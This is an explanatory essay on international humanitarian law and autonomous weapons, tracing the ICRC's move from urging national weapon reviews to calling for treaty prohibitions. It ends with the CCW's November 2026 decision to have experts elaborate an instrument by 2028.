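The 2011 report's requirement that a machine be "capable of implementing IHL" was odd, because IHL places duties on people, armed groups and states, not on weapons. The ICRC gradually moved from asking whether the machine could apply the rules to asking whether its user could.

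The new emphasis was clear by 2017, when the CCW's governmental experts first met as a formal group. The ICRC said in its statement to that meeting, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that the focus must stay on the obligations and responsibilities of humans. It later put the legal point more precisely, saying that those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must themselves make the judgements the law requires. Lawand said in an ICRC news release that "it is humans who apply the law and are obliged to respect it". The same release states that machines cannot exercise the judgements needed to comply, which is a much firmer claim than "may well prove impossible".

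The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, first published in October 2025 and since updated, gives the fullest account of the user's duties. Users cannot know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, so they must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, everywhere the weapon operates and for as long as it is active. They must also allow for relevant changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC holds that users can make this assessment only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings, which reduce the number of possible outcomes.

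At the bridge, a commander could release a weapon for ten minutes to attack tanks on an empty approach road and have a good idea of every likely result. If the commander released it for a day to attack any vehicle within twenty kilometres, they would have to foresee far more, including the garrison's surrender and the bus. Schmitt and Thurnher's tank formation in the desert would probably pass this test if the attack were brief and the commander had reason to think that nobody would be surrendering.

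The user of the weapon still has to deal with the familiar hard cases. The ICRC thinks compliance is especially difficult when the weapon attacks people, because their status can change quickly between activation and strike. It also distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, from those that become military objectives through their purpose or use. A house used as a command post may be a home again the next day, and a general target profile is poorly suited to detecting the change.

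Advances in artificial intelligence affect the 2011 argument more than this one. "May well prove impossible" was a forecast about programming, and better recognition of people and objects would weaken it. The ICRC's position paper treats the integration of AI into targeting as one of the trends that risk eroding existing legal limits, rather than as the remedy. It also warns that if machine learning changes how a weapon works after activation, the user may be unable to predict or explain what it does. Such a weapon could be indiscriminate by nature, even if it were highly capable.

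Better recognition would still help the user, who would have fewer possible strikes to worry about if the weapon rarely mistook a bus for a tank. But it would not help a commander judge in the morning how much military advantage destroying a bridge will bring that afternoon.

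## From legal reviews to a call for new treaty rules

Lawand's practical request to governments in 2013 was to carry out legal reviews. States already had a duty to check whether new weapons were lawful, and the ICRC wanted them to do this for autonomous weapons before anyone used one. Lawand was the main author of the ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews. By 2021 the ICRC had decided that reviews were not enough and was asking for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons.

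### The duty to review a new weapon

The duty of legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and applies during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that designs its own weapon should therefore begin its review at the concept stage and check again as the design changes. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review, because it may have joined treaties that the seller has not. "Means or method" covers more than munitions, so new software that let an existing drone pick its own targets would need a review even if nothing else about the drone changed.

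The reviewer must decide whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". A blinding laser fails the review outright in any state that has joined the 1995 protocol. A weapon that would be unlawful only in some circumstances can pass, usually with limits on how the armed forces may use it. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every crime that could be committed with it.

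The Protocol leaves the procedure to each state. Small teams of government or military lawyers do most of the reviews. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974. The Protocol also does not specify what effect a review must have. In some countries a negative finding stops the purchase, while in others it is advice to whoever makes the decision. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

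### A radar-hunting munition under review

Suppose a state wants to buy a loitering munition that can stay in the air for six hours. It dives at any radar whose signal matches an entry in a stored list of enemy air-defence radars, and no operator approves the strike.

The reviewer would start with the treaties that ban specific weapons. None of them applies, because the munition has an ordinary explosive warhead that throws metal fragments, which X-rays can detect. The warhead also complies with a much older rule against weapons that make wounds worse than their military purpose requires.

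The reviewer next asks whether the munition is indiscriminate by nature, and needs test results from engineers to answer. They might expose the munition to signals from airport, weather and ships' radars, and find that it ignores them in all 300 trials. At 95 per cent confidence, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The result also applies only to radars like those in the trials. The law specifies no acceptable error rate, so the reviewer would probably compare the munition with weapons already in service.

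Compliance with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions depends on where and how the force uses the munition. If an enemy parks a radar beside a school, the munition detects only the radar. The reviewer cannot make the commander's proportionality judgment in advance, but can work out what the commander would need to know and how quickly that information would go out of date. The reviewer might sensibly approve the munition for use at sea and over thinly populated land, with a limit of thirty minutes in the air and a radio link for calling off the attack. These conditions will protect people only if they are included in the operating manual and the training course.

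If the manufacturer replaced the radar sensor with a camera designed to detect armed men, the review would be much harder. The reviewer would need evidence that the munition could distinguish a hunter or a wounded soldier from a lawful target, and in the ICRC's view in 2013, nobody could provide that evidence.

### What "for now" meant in 2013

In its questions and answers of 2 September 2013, the ICRC said it was not joining the calls for a ban or a moratorium "pour l'heure" (for now). It urged states to examine the fundamental legal, ethical and societal questions before developing autonomous weapons or deploying them in armed conflict. It added that IHL required this, which slightly overstates the treaty obligation, because Article 36 requires a finding on legality but not an answer to every ethical or social question.

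The ICRC kept this reply in the version it issued after its March 2014 meeting, but changed the wording to "further developed or deployed". By then it considered some weapons already in service to be autonomous, so it could no longer ask states to settle the questions before developing any.

The ICRC's position differed from the other two proposals mainly in who would decide and when. The pre-emptive ban that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded in its *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 14-15 November* (2013) would have required a government with a prototype to abandon it permanently, while Heyns's moratorium would have required it only to stop temporarily. The ICRC would have let the government continue, provided that it reviewed the weapon and did not use it unless it could guarantee respect for the law.

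The ICRC strongly doubted that such weapons could comply, so that last condition came close to a moratorium on using them. But the government that wanted the weapon would also judge whether the condition had been met. The ICRC did not explain why it did not join the calls. It was still consulting on the law, and by saying "for now" it could change its position later without contradicting itself.

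### How much a national review can settle

In an April 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates, the British group Article 36 argued against relying on legal reviews. The group is named after the review provision and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Fewer than thirty states were then known to have any review procedure, and little was known about how many of these procedures worked. The paper argued that only states thinking of acquiring autonomous weapons would review them, and that other governments would have no say even though the weapons might be used against their people.

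The group also expected reviewers in different states to disagree about the same munition, because only some states take human rights law into account. Reviewers tend to look at one weapon at a time, often after the government has in effect decided to buy it. Each approval can make the next one easier, and nobody considers the overall loss of human control.

Testing is a more basic problem. The experts the ICRC convened in March 2014 found no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. The radar munition is fairly easy to test because engineers can list the signals it may encounter, but they cannot list everything a camera might see in a town.

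Learning makes a weapon harder to review. A review covers the version that the engineers tested. If the manufacturer retrains the software in June, the approval from March no longer shows how the weapon will behave, and the state should review it again, which is slow but possible. If the weapon keeps learning after a soldier activates it, no reviewer can examine the new version before it attacks. The state could forbid such learning, and a careful reviewer would probably insist on this.

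The group pointed to a lack of evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. This is weak support for its case, because states rarely publicise the weapons they reject. Unless a treaty came with inspections, each government would still judge its own weapons against the new rules. The group accepted that reviews would remain useful and argued that a treaty would make them more consistent.

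It was more convincing when it said that reviewers had no agreed rule on how much control a person must keep over an attack. A reviewer can compare a weapon with the law but cannot supply a rule that states have not agreed on. The ICRC had by then reached a similar view. It welcomed reviews, as the group's paper records, but said states could not leave the "fundamental questions" about the human role "solely" to them. It wanted states to seek common ground on limits to autonomy in the critical functions.

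### The case for existing law

One government had told the CCW that Article 36 was "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". This is reasonable, since the drafters of 1977 could not list the weapons of the next century and so wrote a duty that would apply to any of them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to define them, and the ICRC changed its own definition within seven months of September 2013. A reviewer can assess what a particular munition does without deciding whether it counts as autonomous.

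The United States was still making a version of this argument in 2026. In a working paper of 4 November, described by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and Japan had argued in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of the countries with the most advanced technology.

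Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, and a new treaty would not help if a state that skipped its legal review ignored the treaty too. But states can easily relax guidance that is easy to revise. In March 2026 the ICRC described a trend towards loosening the constraints on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons and what the weapons may attack. Until then, forces had mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Relying on existing law also works better when governments agree on what it requires, and after twelve years of talks they had not agreed on what it requires for human control.

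### From limits to prohibitions

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the CCW held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before its Fifth Review Conference set up a formal group of governmental experts. Lawand's London address of April 2016 still stopped short of calling for an outright ban. According to the ICRC, she said that states broadly agreed on the need to keep human control over weapons and the use of force, and that the ICRC had called on them to set limits on autonomy.

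The ICRC then moved from serious doubt about the weapons Lawand had discussed in 2013 to a conclusion that they were unlawful under existing law. In a statement on limits, it said that a weapon system beyond human control "would be unlawful by its very nature", and identified such systems as the "so-called 'fully autonomous weapon systems'". This settled little in practice, since hardly any government was proposing to give up control entirely. The dispute was over weapons that people still partly controlled, and for these the ICRC wanted states to agree on a minimum level of human control.

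In March 2019 the ICRC told the governmental experts that human responsibility should guide the limits. The options before them already included a legally binding instrument. In a later paper for a seminar in Brazil, Lawand considered whether the CCW needed a new protocol.

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons. These would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. It also proposed that people supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off. The ICRC based its position on the difficulty of anticipating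 and limiting what autonomous weapons do.

The radar munition could still be legal under these rules. Its targets are military by nature, and the thirty-minute limit and the radio link are the kinds of restrictions the ICRC had in mind. The camera version would be illegal because it attacks people, however well it performed in tests. A sentry gun that fires at intruders without approval would also be illegal, at least in that mode.

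IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the first prohibition would mostly make an existing rule more explicit. The second would change the law more. Soldiers are lawful targets, and a machine that could reliably recognise them and notice when they surrendered would not obviously break any existing rule. The ICRC's reasons for proposing to ban it anyway were partly ethical. The important change from Lawand's 2013 argument is that better technology would no longer be enough to make such a weapon acceptable.

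This demand was still narrower than the campaign's in 2013, since armed forces could keep autonomous weapons that attack objects. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* linked the new position to a UN report about munitions in Libya that were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The report did not establish that they had attacked anyone on their own, but it made the subject look less hypothetical. Article 36 wanted the CCW's next review conference to start negotiations or, failing that, states to start them elsewhere. The conference ended that December without a mandate to negotiate.

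### The decision of November 2026

In 2023 the CCW states asked the governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair developed these elements in successive drafts. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had done so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

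The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It calls for responsible human command and for suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale. It also says that people should be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. The report addresses bias in data and operators' tendency to trust a machine too much, and states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Several of these measures resemble the restrictions that the ICRC proposed in 2021. But the report contains neither of the ICRC's proposed prohibitions, and the ICRC complained that it left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support. A week before the experts finished, the ICRC (2026) had published a working paper on what a legally binding instrument should contain.

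Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Seventh Review Conference, then proposed a mandate to complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained.

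The table compares the main proposals with what the conference adopted.

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

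A majority supported a protocol at the start of the week. The talks ran past the conference's last scheduled day into the morning of Saturday 21 November. At about two that morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold (2026) gives this account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* and plainly sympathizes with the majority, but the wording the states adopted, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", is consistent with it.

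The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, instructs the experts to specify how IHL applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They must also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for the elements of an instrument. The first session will open on 1 March 2027.

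The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, it called the conference a missed opportunity but saw a strong signal in the number of states that had wanted negotiations. It repeated its call for a treaty with both 2021 prohibitions.

The experts must agree on their 2028 report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol. The majority could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. That treaty would probably be stricter than a CCW protocol, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out. In those countries, national reviews under existing law would remain the main legal check on a new autonomous weapon.
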